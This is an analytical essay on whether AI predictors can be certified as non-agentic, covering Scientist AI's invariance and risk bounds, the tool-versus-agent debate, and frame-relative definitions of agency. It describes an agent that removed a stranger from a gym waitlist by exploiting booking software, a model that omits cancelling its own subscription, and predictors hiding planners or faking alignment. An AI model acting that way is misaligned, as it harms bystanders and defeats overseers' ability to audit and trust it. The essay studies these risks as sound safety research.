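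- A training process is invariant if it turns σ*Q* into σ*Q*′ with the same probability as it turns *Q* into *Q*′.

The design requires this invariance of the objective and the training process, but not of the Predictor. A network that starts with random weights will almost certainly give lopsided answers at first, and it will make lopsided errors during training. A predictor that answers 1/2 to every question is perfectly invariant but useless, so invariance doesn't imply accuracy.

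The intended end point of training has the property exactly. This is the Bayesian posterior, *P*ₙ, which is what the prior becomes after conditioning on the dataset *D*. Relabelling leaves *D* alone, because *D* lies in the past. It also leaves prior probabilities alone. So

*P*ₙ(σ*y* | σ*x*) = *P*₀(σ*y*, σ*x*, *D*) / *P*₀(σ*x*, *D*) = *P*₀(*y*, *x*, *D*) / *P*₀(*x*, *D*) = *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*).

An objective that rewards outcomes is not invariant. Suppose a sunny future and a rainy one are otherwise equally probable, and the objective favours one of two equally accurate predictors because using it makes the sunny future more likely. If we swap sun and rain, the objective must favour the other predictor. An invariant objective would give both predictors the same scores as before the swap, so this one is not invariant. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an informal argument about the most typical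 violations. They leave open whether training with no explicit reward for consequences is always invariant.

### A walk that follows its own forecast

The property matters most when a forecast affects what it forecasts, because accuracy alone may then fail to settle what the forecaster should say. The paper's example is a counter on a number line. It starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each turn, a forecaster publishes the probability that the counter will go right. A random number between 0 and 1 then decides the step, and the counter goes right if the number is below the forecast. Forecasts under 1/4 count as 1/4 and those over 3/4 count as 3/4. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, evidently by mistake, since a forecast of 0.7 would then come true only 30% of the time.)

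Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 comes true, so if the forecaster says 0.6, the counter goes right 60% of the time. The forecaster could say 0.75 whenever the counter is left of 3, 0.25 whenever it is right of 3, and 0.5 when it is at 3. Nobody checking the forecaster's record could fault it, but in the long run the counter would spend a third of its time on 3 and about 78% within one step of it.

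Invariance rules this forecaster out. Consider the relabelling that swaps left and right throughout the future. It replaces each random number *r* with 1 − *r*, and it gives each position the opposite of the forecast that the mirror-image position had. The example assumes that every possible published forecast is equally likely in advance, so the swap preserves the prior. An invariant forecaster's probability of "right" at position *z* must then equal its probability of "left" at −*z*. Let *b*(*z*) be the forecast for "right" minus 1/2, so that a positive *b* pushes the counter to the right. The condition becomes

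*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

The forecaster that homes in on 3 has a *b* of +0.25 at both 1 and −1, but the condition requires opposite signs at those points. A forecaster that homes in on 0 has a *b* of −0.25 at 1 and +0.25 at −1, which the condition allows. Bengio and colleagues themselves point out that invariance does not protect against a target that the symmetry leaves in place.

The protected set also depends on where the counter starts, although the paper omits this. A relabelling must preserve the past, which includes the starting position. If the counter started at 3, its mirror would be at 3, and the same rule would allow a forecaster to home in on 3.

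More symmetry gives more protection. In a second version of the example, the positions form a ring, and a random draw after deployment decides where the counter starts. Relabellings can now rotate the ring, so an invariant forecaster must treat all positions alike and cannot steer toward any of them. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has and how many of them a predictor's questions can express. The paper calls this a critical caveat but does not analyse it.

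### Moving the target from outside

The following construction, which is not in the paper, adds a wrapper to the forecaster that homes on 0. That forecaster is invariant on the number line. The wrapper subtracts 3 from the real position, runs the forecaster on the result, and publishes the output as the forecast for the real position.

| Real position | Position the wrapper reports | Published forecast for "right" |
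|---|---|---|
| −2 | −5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The counter now homes in on 3. The published forecasts all come true, even though they are the ones invariance was supposed to rule out. The forecaster still gives the same answer to each question.

The wrapper supplies the target, 3, and the forecaster supplies the pull toward it. If we replace the forecaster with one that always outputs 0.5, which is also invariant and accurate, the counter wanders off. If we replace it with one that pushes away from 0, the counter moves away from 3. A supplier who promised only that the forecaster was accurate and invariant would therefore not have shown that it adds no goal of its own.

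A defender of Scientist AI could reply that nobody is supposed to train a forecaster that homes on 0, because the training target is the posterior. Before anyone has chosen a forecast, the posterior for the next step is 1/2 at every position, because every forecast is equally likely and their effects average out. A wrapper that subtracts 3 from the position would not change the output of such a forecaster. This is a good reply, but it relies on the Predictor having come close to its target, not on the invariance of the training.

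The wrapper also has a simpler way to steer, which works even if the Predictor is perfect. The design trains the Predictor to answer questions of the form "if we publish *q*, how likely is a step to the right?" In the walk, the correct answer is *q*, for any *q* between 1/4 and 3/4. The wrapper can therefore steer the walk toward 3 by publishing 0.75 to the left of 3 and 0.25 to the right of it, and every forecast will match the Predictor's answer. The whole goal is then in the wrapper.

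Bengio and colleagues anticipate this kind of freedom. When several forecasts would each come true, they require the wrapper to choose among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by publishing the least committal forecast, which in the walk would presumably be 1/2. The 2025 paper proposed asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI's answers have no effect. That removes the freedom to steer, but the answers may be wrong about the real world, where people do read them.

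### From neutral training to a safety bound

Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as starting and ending with a harmless network. The network is random at first, so it has no coherent goals, and at the end it matches a posterior that has no preferences. The danger is that it acquires a goal in between, and no real training run reaches the end.

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* is about these intermediate predictors. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the AI system copying itself to a server outside its operators' control, and put a guardrail around the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of the harm compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds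 the answer.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it over a whole deployment, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit the designers choose. A limit of 0.1, for instance, would allow a 1% risk to grow to about 1.1%. The increase is calculated from the posterior, since nobody knows the true probabilities. A dangerous predictor usually has to underestimate the risk of harm repeatedly, because otherwise the guardrail would stop it.

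The argument then sorts predictors into bands by their training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. It uses two quantities:

- *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training. The paper writes it *R*_shell.
- *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. The paper writes it *C*_bad.

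After any amount of training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most *C* times what it was at the start, and so at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability of getting a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, weighted by how often training ends up in each. An average can't exceed its largest member, so

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here is how the bound works with invented figures, for *C* = 50.

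| Training loss | Dangerous at the start, per million | Most that training allows, per million | Share of trained predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 50 | 1% |
| Middle | 4 | 200 | 9% |
| Low | 2 | 100 | 90% |

*R* is 4 in a million and *C* is 50, so the theorem gives a bound of 200 in a million, or one chance in 5,000. Weighting the bands by where training ends up gives a slightly lower bound of about 109 in a million. If *C* were 250,000, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

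The proof takes a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues say that it is only algebra once one grants the condition on *C*. That condition requires only that *C* be finite, but the certificate is useful only if *C* is far smaller than 1/*R*. They argue for this but do not prove it. Readers who reject the condition on *C* can instead use a simpler result in an appendix, that the system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited computing power, provided that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail.

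### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is serious psychological damage to 100 healthy users. Suppose this harm occurs only if the guardrail approves 100 bad replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

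A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent. A predictor that has failed to learn that isolating someone from their friends is harmful will approve bad replies of that kind for every user. If one predictor in 1,000 has a gap like that, and the gap alone is enough to cause the harm, the fraction is one in 1,000, however many replies the harm takes. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. But the illustration is much of the reason *R* looks negligible, and its number is tiny because it assumes independence.

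An appendix gives a more careful geometric argument. It treats a predictor's deviation from the posterior as an arrow in a space with one direction for each question, and calculates how often a random arrow would point mostly along the few directions that matter for the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 directions matter and that danger requires half of the arrow's squared length to lie in those 10. A random arrow has 1% of its squared length there on average, and the appendix's formula puts the chance of 50% below 10⁻³⁵⁰. This assumes that all directions are equally likely. According to the appendix, the advantage can collapse if the harmful directions coincide with ones in which the loss barely changes, because a band then contains many predictors that deviate that way. A blind spot shared across thousands of conversations could be such a direction, especially if training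 seldom includes questions about it. The paper therefore requires training to include a minimum share of questions about the specified harm.

### A planner inside the predictor

The best-known objection to certifying by training is that a network may develop goals that nobody rewarded. AI safety researchers call a network that has learned to search and plan on its own an *inner optimiser*. In *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor objected that people who worry about goal-seeking predictors assume an agent locked in a box, whereas predictors are built by fitting a model to past observations. The reply was that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, something that chooses by expected results, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

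Bengio and colleagues reply that their argument does not depend on how the Predictor works internally. If the Predictor reaches the posterior exactly, its answers match the posterior's, whatever process computes them. If it does not, an inner optimiser can cause harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers to questions that matter for safety. Such patterns are rare, and training never rewards them for succeeding. The posterior may contain detailed models of malicious agents, just as a detective's theory contains a murderer. If the evidence pointed to such an agent, an honest Predictor would raise its estimate of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

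That shifts the dispute to the size of *C*, because training can favour dangerous predictors without rewarding danger. Suppose that among random predictors with a given loss, one in a billion contains a general-purpose planner, and that one planner in 1,000 has a harmful goal and is able to pursue it. If nothing else is dangerous, *R* is 10⁻¹². Now suppose that planning is very useful for prediction, so that after training nearly every predictor in the band contains a planner. The dangerous fraction has risen to one in 1,000. *C* is a billion, even though training never looked at a single consequence. (These figures are again invented.)

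The paper acknowledges that training can select for a feature, such as capability, that happens to be correlated with danger. It argues that the resulting increase in danger should be small compared with how rare the geometry makes dangerous predictors, since a feature would have to carry a lot of information about a particular harm to single out the predictors that cause it. In the planner example, though, a feature unconnected to any particular harm provides most of that information. Whether real predictors resemble the example is an empirical question, which the paper suggests studying by comparing predictors with the same loss to see whether anything visible to the training algorithm, such as gradients, helps to tell which ones are dangerous.

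A related objection is that the Predictor's internal representations may contain the truth while its outputs give something else. Researchers call this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Scientist AI tries to make the reasoning explicit. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes relevant statements in ordinary language, and the Predictor gives each a probability, from which the system can compute its final answer. If the stated reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities are inconsistent and the loss goes up. Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem, because a network could hold beliefs that its statements never express. They again rely on the claim that harmful use of those beliefs would require rare, coordinated errors, so the answers to both objections depend on *R* and *C*.

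In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed the earlier version of the Scientist AI proposal and six other ways of making AI safe, asking which of seven general problems could defeat each one. Scientist AI did well on four, including deceptive alignment, where a system pretends to share its developers' aims until it can safely stop. Dung and Mai reasoned that such deception arguably requires agency. This reasoning is fair if the training works as intended, but a certifier cannot use it as evidence that the training worked.

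They had two main doubts. One was that any sufficiently capable system might develop agency, or might do harm without it, for example by manipulating people or by helping someone who wanted to misuse it. The other was that a system trained this way would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong incentive to use something else. Bengio and colleagues argue that the design need not lose predictive power, because contextualised data contain everything the original text did, with labels added, but they say an implementation would have to demonstrate this.

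### What a certificate would rest on

Unlike a test result, a certificate of this kind would rest mostly on evidence about how the component was trained. *Safety from Honesty* says that consequence-invariance is difficult to test from outside, because exposing a violation requires finding a symmetry of the world that moves the relevant events. A certifier would have to inspect the training code, the data and the rule for choosing among saved versions. Checking the data for false claims would not be enough, because somebody could select true records so that the honest posterior itself led people toward harm. The argument sets that possibility aside.

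Nobody can simply measure *R* and *C* either. The authors propose to train many predictors and search for dangerous ones at each level of loss. This could refute the claim that *R* is small, if the search found many, but finding none would not establish it. Even if a search that never missed a dangerous predictor found none among 1,000 random samples, that would only support a fraction below about 0.3%, a much weaker bound than one in a million. The samples are also hard to get, because *R* describes random predictors with a given loss, and random predictors hardly ever have a low loss. The authors mention methods from statistical physics that might help estimate such fractions, but say that probes of this kind cannot certify anything on their own.

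Several of the paper's conditions must also still hold after the component is sold. The last column below is inferred from the paper's conditions, as the paper doesn't give such a list.

| Condition | What it requires | How a customer could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualised data | The Predictor trains only on facts and attributed records, and does not start from a pretrained language model | Fine-tune it on ordinary text |
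| No reward for consequences | Training updates and the choice of version ignore the effects of deployed answers | Keep whichever version gets the best results with users |
| No memory | Each answer depends only on the current question | Put a log of earlier exchanges into each question |
| Audited wrapper | Every choice made outside the Predictor follows explicit, audited criteria | Write private code that nobody audits |
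| Adequate guardrail | Even the honest posterior stays within the risk limit over a whole deployment | Use it for longer, or for something with other risks |

The memory condition shows how little we may learn about a system from a component's own properties. The paper defines the Predictor as stateless, meaning that it keeps no record of earlier questions, and presents this as further protection against strategies that need such a record. But a wrapper can keep the record and supply it to the Predictor, and the paper's own guardrail may include past questions in the context it provides. The Predictor is still stateless by the paper's definition, even though the system containing it keeps a record.

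The guardrail condition has a similar gap, which the paper describes. The guardrail checks one release at a time, and many acceptable releases may add up to an unacceptable risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, and the increases added up, a 1% risk would become a 60% risk without any single answer looking alarming. Whoever deploys the system has to establish how the increases combine and then limit the total risk for the whole period. A supplier can't do this in advance for a customer whose use it doesn't know.

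Excluding agentic wrappers from the guarantees leaves out a lot, because Bengio and colleagues expect any agency that a product needs to come from its wrapper. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case from Australia in which an agent went wrong on a trivial task. A man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the top of the list. An honest Predictor might have warned that this would harm somebody, but the warning could have prevented the harm only if the agent's software had queried the Predictor and acted on the answer.

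Lu and Bengio accordingly make the Predictor one safeguard among several, alongside limits on what the agent can access, independent checks and monitoring. They add that the boundary of the system being assured is relative. It may enclose a model alone or an agent with its wrapper and guardrails, and once someone has assured that combination, it can become a component of a larger system that also needs assurance.

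## The case that agency belongs to whole systems, not components

Suppose LawZero achieves everything it hopes to and delivers a predictor that has no goals and never slants its answers. A customer can still build a goal-seeking system around it in an afternoon, without retraining or tampering with it. Sceptics conclude that agency belongs to assembled systems, so it makes no sense to certify a component as non-agentic.

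### How a forecast becomes a plan

The basic argument needs only a predictor that can predict what would happen if a given action were taken. A wrapper lists some actions, queries the predictor about each one, and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. The one-line program that steered the mouse toward the cheese did this with two actions.

The wrapper gets its competence from the predictor, and a short calculation shows how much. (It is a standard one and does not come from the debate described below.) Let *V*(*a*) be the true chance that action *a* succeeds, and suppose that no forecast is off by more than *e*. At worst, the predictor overrates the chosen action by *e* and underrates the best one by *e*, so

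*V*(chosen) ≥ *V*(best) − 2*e*.

If the forecasts are good to within 3 percentage points, the wrapper's choice is within 6 points of the best action on the list. The sceptics' argument follows from the same inequality. If this wrapper is guaranteed to fall more than 20 points short of the best action, the predictor must be wrong by more than 10 points about at least one action. A certificate that ruled out planners would therefore rule out the accurate predictors that people want to buy.

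One condition of the calculation is that the predictor must forecast the effects of an action, not just what usually accompanies it. People who phone for an ambulance die sooner, on average, than people who don't, and a wrapper that treated this correlation as an effect of phoning would never phone. A predictor limited to such correlations would be a poor basis for planning, but it would also give users poor advice.

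The list of actions must also be short enough to check. A plan with ten steps and 20 options at each step has about 10 trillion versions, and a wrapper that checked a million of them per second would need about four months. For most real problems, something has to propose a shorter list.

### The tool-AI debate

This argument goes back at least to an email exchange between Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn (2011). Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Tallinn was a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI. Karnofsky imagined a very capable AI as a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly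 queries the AI about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Tallinn later asked whether it would be trivial to add such a loop. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". He said a program that could only send data would not necessarily accomplish as much as a well-funded person with a body, but he thought the arguments that it would find a way to overpower people were probably correct. He agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to seize power than about anyone adding a loop to it.

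Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, presented the idea to the public as a distinction between tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would do best by some measure. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and so could choose to build tools. He called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something.

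Sceptics can use the same description. If a tool and an agent differ only in their last step, a tool is an agent with one instruction missing. Karnofsky was advising people who build whole systems and can leave that instruction out. But a supplier sells only the calculation, so the customer decides whether to add the instruction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, focused more on the steps that the tool keeps. He pointed out that Google Maps does not score every possible route. When there are too many options to check, the answer depends on both how the software searches and what it searches for. Anyone can work out what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but it took decades of mathematics and computing to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. So even perfect forecasts of what each action would do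 don't determine which action a tool will suggest.

Yudkowsky had a similar worry about the summary, that a tool might choose explanations for their effect on the user's beliefs. The full explanation of a chess program's recommended move is a tree of billions of positions, so the program has to select what to show. In his view, an instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody turns it into mathematics.

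His point about search complicates the best reply to the wrapper argument, which is that people can audit a goal written in readable code. Anyone who reads Tallinn's master program can see that its goal is to remove oxygen, and can refuse to run it. Nobody can yet read a goal from a neural network's weights so easily. But auditing the wrapper is enough only if the wrapper's goal alone guides the choice.

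Suppose an office asks a model to list ways of cutting costs and forecast the savings from each, and a wrapper picks the option with the largest forecast. Every forecast is accurate, but the model never lists cancelling its own subscription. An auditor would find no goal in the wrapper except saving money, and no errors in the forecasts. To find the omission, the auditor has to add options to the list and check whether the wrapper would have picked any of them. A promise that a component adds no goal of its own must therefore cover the plans it proposes as well as the forecasts it makes.

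Wrappers for language models also tend to be less readable than Tallinn's. The goal may be a sentence such as "improve customer satisfaction". An auditor can read that sentence, but part of the goal depends on how the model interprets it.

### Whether anyone would write the loop

So far the argument shows only that a short wrapper is possible, not that anyone will write one. A defender of certificates can fairly reply that agency is therefore possible but not necessarily likely. To answer this, sceptics need an economic argument as well as a logical one.

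In 2011, Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the two, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Yudkowsky replied that most software already acts without human approval. For example, computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix automatically. People overlook this because they notice only the small part of software that they interact with.

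*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives the fullest version of the economic argument. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule of computing under which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to produce a recommendation and a person takes one minute to check it. If the model becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes about 1.09 minutes, and the person accounts for 92% of it. The model's owner therefore gains more by removing the person as the model improves.

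People may also stop being useful as reviewers. In the computer-assisted chess that Gwern describes, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure for it to remain.

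*Aren't AIs just tools?* (from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book on AI risk) makes a more recent version of the same claim, that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Karnofsky's guess about what would tempt people has held up badly. But he also argued, without relying on that guess, that if people will race to launch unsafe agents, the remedy is security measures that stop them. He thereby accepts that the danger lies in how people use the predictor, and makes someone other than the supplier responsible for preventing it.

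Gwern adds that agency makes a tool more intelligent. Programs learn faster and answer better when they can choose which data to study, which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to compute. He also argues that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and just answer questions. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. He is also comparing the best possible systems, which may not be the ones a company can afford to train.

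The larger problem for certification is that this argument counts any internal choice as an action. A network that weights one word of a sentence more than another has made a choice in some sense, but it has not steered anything outside itself. A certifier could agree that good predictors make many such choices and still certify that a predictor is not trying to change the world.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool can become an agent. A person might ask a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them, so the best plan may be to let it act. In that case, the tool's honest advice would be to add the software that lets it act, although a person would still have to take that advice.

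None of these economic arguments shows that a certificate is false, because a predictor could have no goal of its own and still end up inside an agent in 99 installations out of 100. But a buyer who took "non-agentic" to describe the finished product would then nearly always be wrong.

### A language model as a processor

A mathematical result seems to support the sceptics more strongly. A language model that reads texts of limited length and always gives the same reply to the same text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of possible states and so cannot perform some computations. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that an existing model can carry out any computation with only an external memory and a simple wrapper added.

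Schuurmans's proof uses a Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other computer if someone puts the right symbols on its tape at the start. He chose a very small one with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. One of its rules is that if the machine is in state A and reads 0, it writes 0, moves one place to the right and goes into state B.

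Schuurmans stored the tape in an ordinary computer memory, along with a written prompt for each state. The system then repeats this cycle:

1. The wrapper fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current place on the tape.
2. The model reads the prompt, which amounts to "here is a result, but if the symbol is 1, use this other result instead", and outputs the result that applies.
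3. The wrapper finds the instructions in that output by matching simple text patterns. It writes the new symbol, moves one place and selects the next prompt.

The cycle ends when the next prompt is a special instruction to halt. Schuurmans kept the wrapper's processing simple so that nobody could say the wrapper was doing all the computing. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights frozen and set to output the most probable text.

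To prove that the system works, Schuurmans only had to check that the model gave the right output for every prompt it could receive. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 prompts. The model got all 29 right. Several other models failed, and he could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

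A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), describes this result's need for external pattern-matching as a weakness. It concludes that external memory is unnecessary, because a model can perform any computation by generating text piece by piece and reading its earlier output. This still requires a loop that feeds the model's outputs back to it as inputs.

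Planning is a kind of computation, so Schuurmans' system can run any planning program if it is given the right starting tape. If someone connects the system to sensors and motors, it can control any agent that a computer could control. A supplier therefore cannot promise that the model will never be part of an agent, even though the model only has to follow 29 simple instructions.

But "can be part of any computation" is a much weaker claim than "tends to become an agent". If someone replaced the model in this system with a table of 29 entries, every program would run exactly as before, including every program that pursues a goal. By the replacement test proposed earlier, the model adds no goal, because any goals come from the tape. Engineers can build the logic of any computer from a single type of logic gate, and nobody says that those gates tend to become agents. To show a tendency, a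 sceptic would need evidence that the theorem doesn't provide, either about which tapes people are likely to load or about some bias in the model toward particular outcomes.

The proof is also an example of a successful component check. Nobody understands everything a 540-billion-parameter model might do, but Schuurmans could verify its part in the system because he knew the wrapper would only ever send it 29 prompts.

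The certifier could not have given a comparable guarantee about everything the system might do with an unknown tape. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every starting tape, whether a universal machine will halt. If a customer set the system to send an email when it halted, no certifier would have a general method for telling which tapes would lead to an email. Real memories are finite, so the question can be answered in principle, but nobody could check every case for a memory of any useful size.

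### Agency relative to a frame

Both arguments so far assume that people can recognise an agent once someone has assembled it. Abel and colleagues argue that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent until an observer has chosen a reference frame. They make this argument separately for each of the four conditions in an existing definition of agency.

An agent needs a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network, or around only the last few layers and treat everything before them as the environment. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that quantities such as the program's best policy can change with the boundary. With a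 language model, somebody has to decide whether the component includes the code that picks a word using the model's probabilities.

An agent must also be the source of its actions. A wall hit by a wrecking ball moves, but the energy comes from the ball and its operator. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. The causal account tries to make this distinction precise, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

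Having a goal is the condition that causes the most trouble, because every behaviour fits some goal. A rock's behaviour, for example, fits the goal of rolling downhill, but also the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have to exclude such cases with an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and that principle helps determine which systems have goals.

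Finally, an agent adapts. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, one can say that it adapts because its moves change with the position, or that it never adapts because it follows a single fixed rule. Abel and colleagues hold that either description can be right, depending on which changes in behaviour the observer counts as adaptation.

They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples show that each condition allows more than one frame, but not that all frames are equally good. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also mention that it would be less so if we preferred the frame that best predicts or explains the system. That principle would count against a frame in which a rock wants people to recognise it as a rock, because assuming this doesn't help predict the rock's path.

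### Ten moves, three scores

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already quantified predictive usefulness in *Agents and Devices*. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device and describes its response to each kind of input, and the other treats it as an agent and describes its goal. They start each explanation at 50% probability and use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does.

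Suppose a mouse on dry ground can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right. In ten trials, five with the cheese on each side, it walks to the cheese every time. This example uses a simplified form of the paper's method, with a single possible goal. If the mouse is an agent that wants cheese, it makes the best move with some unknown reliability. If every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance, the probability of ten best moves in a row is 1/11.

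If the mouse is a device, it has a separate unknown habit for each kind of input. Five identical responses to "cheese on the left" have a probability of 1/6, and so do five to "cheese on the right", which makes 1/36 for all ten. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore

(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 0.77.

That figure depends on how the observer records the inputs and moves:

| What the observer records | Kinds of input | Probability if a device | Probability if an agent | Chance that it is an agent |
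|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether each move is toward the cheese or away from it | 1 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 0.50 |
| The side the cheese is on, and moves left or right | 2 | 1/36 | 1/11 | 0.77 |
| The same, and whether a lamp is on | 4 | 1/144 | 1/11 | 0.93 |

In the last row, the lamp is on for two of the five trials on each side. The mouse ignores it and makes the same ten moves as before, but the lamp raises the mouse's score because the device explanation now needs four habits instead of two. The honest predictor and its wrapper would also make the same ten moves and get the same three scores.

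Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this in their subtitle, which describes the definition as relative. They also discuss how much the results depend on what counts as a device. If a device can be any computer program, some devices contain a planner, so the agent explanation can never be favoured over the device explanation by more than a fixed factor. The observer can prevent this by penalising slow programs, but then almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this by penalising complicated goals more heavily.

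Their method and the causal test can also give different results for the same component. The Go-playing program AlphaGo includes a network that can play at a high level without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues observe that a mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. On their account, the network is therefore strongly suited to description as an agent, although a frozen network of this kind generally isn't an agent under the causal test.

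The score devised by MacDermott and colleagues depends on which goal the observer asks about. For a given goal, they consider every level of success the system could reach, and find the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. The score is based on whichever of these policies predicts the system best. The mouse that scores 0.69 for getting cheese, because it always walks to it, scores 0 for the goal of being on the left if the cheese is equally often on each side. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, its score for being on the left rises to 0.37, although the mouse is still following the same rule. (The last two figures come from applying their definition to this example.)

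Looking inside the system may not avoid the problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition MacDermott and colleagues use, and finds that researchers who probe a model's internal states for goals have trouble deciding what should count as a goal. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

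The natural reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame and still be usable. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but police can enforce speed limits because everyone measures speed relative to the road. A certifier could state the boundary, the variables, the goals considered and the changes in behaviour that count, and then give a verdict that other people can check. Miehling and colleagues do something like this when they note that AI researchers apply looser conditions for agency than researchers who study human behaviour do, and then choose a functional definition to work from.

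This reply is right, but no general rule converts a verdict about a component into a verdict about the customer's system. Speed does have such a rule, since anyone who knows the passenger's speed relative to the train, and the train's speed relative to the track, can work out the passenger's speed relative to the track. The theorem of Jørgensen and colleagues about higher-level descriptions allows verdicts to be converted, but only in one direction and under strict conditions.

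The customer or a regulator should set the frame before the supplier runs the tests. A supplier who chose the frame could draw the boundary around the frozen weights and count only changes to the weights as adaptation. Every frozen model would then be non-agentic by definition, including one trained to break into computers, and the certificate would be worthless even though it stated its frame.

### Which promises survive

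Defenders of certificates can also question the claim that agency belongs to whole systems. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas have proposed decomposing agency, on the grounds that capability can be separated from desire. In the mouse software, the ability to forecast is in the predictor and the preference for cheese is in the wrapper. The whole system seeks cheese, but an inspector can still find out which part the preference came from. Similarly, a factory can certify an engine's power even though top speed is a property of the whole car.

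Capability and desire are not guaranteed to sit in separate components. If a company trains a model and its wrapper together to complete tasks, the preference for completing them may be spread across both. The model that never suggested cancelling its own subscription also had a preference that nobody could have found by reading the wrapper. A designer therefore has to build in this separation, and a certifier has to verify it.

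| Argument | What it defeats | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Short wrapper | The promise that no system containing P is an agent, if P is an accurate predictor | The claim that P showed no agency when tested, that it is not itself an agent, or that it adds no goal of its own |
| Universality | The same promise, even if P can only follow a few dozen simple instructions | The same three claims |
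| Frame-dependence | Any claim about agency that does not state a frame, including the claim that P is not itself an agent in any surroundings | The same three claims, once the certifier states a frame |

The sceptics have shown that nobody can certify a finished system by examining one component. They also conclude that nobody can certify anything about the component itself, but that doesn't follow. A supplier may still be able to show that, within a stated frame, a component adds no goal of its own, as long as the evidence covers what the component proposes as well as what it predicts.

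## Whether feedback makes a predictor steer the world

Even if a component adds no goal of its own when it ships, customers may build it into feedback loops, where its outputs affect its later inputs, retraining or selection. Some people expect such loops to turn a plain predictor into something that steers events, even if nobody writes a goal into the wrapper. Others expect only ordinary error and drift, meaning gradual change without any aim.

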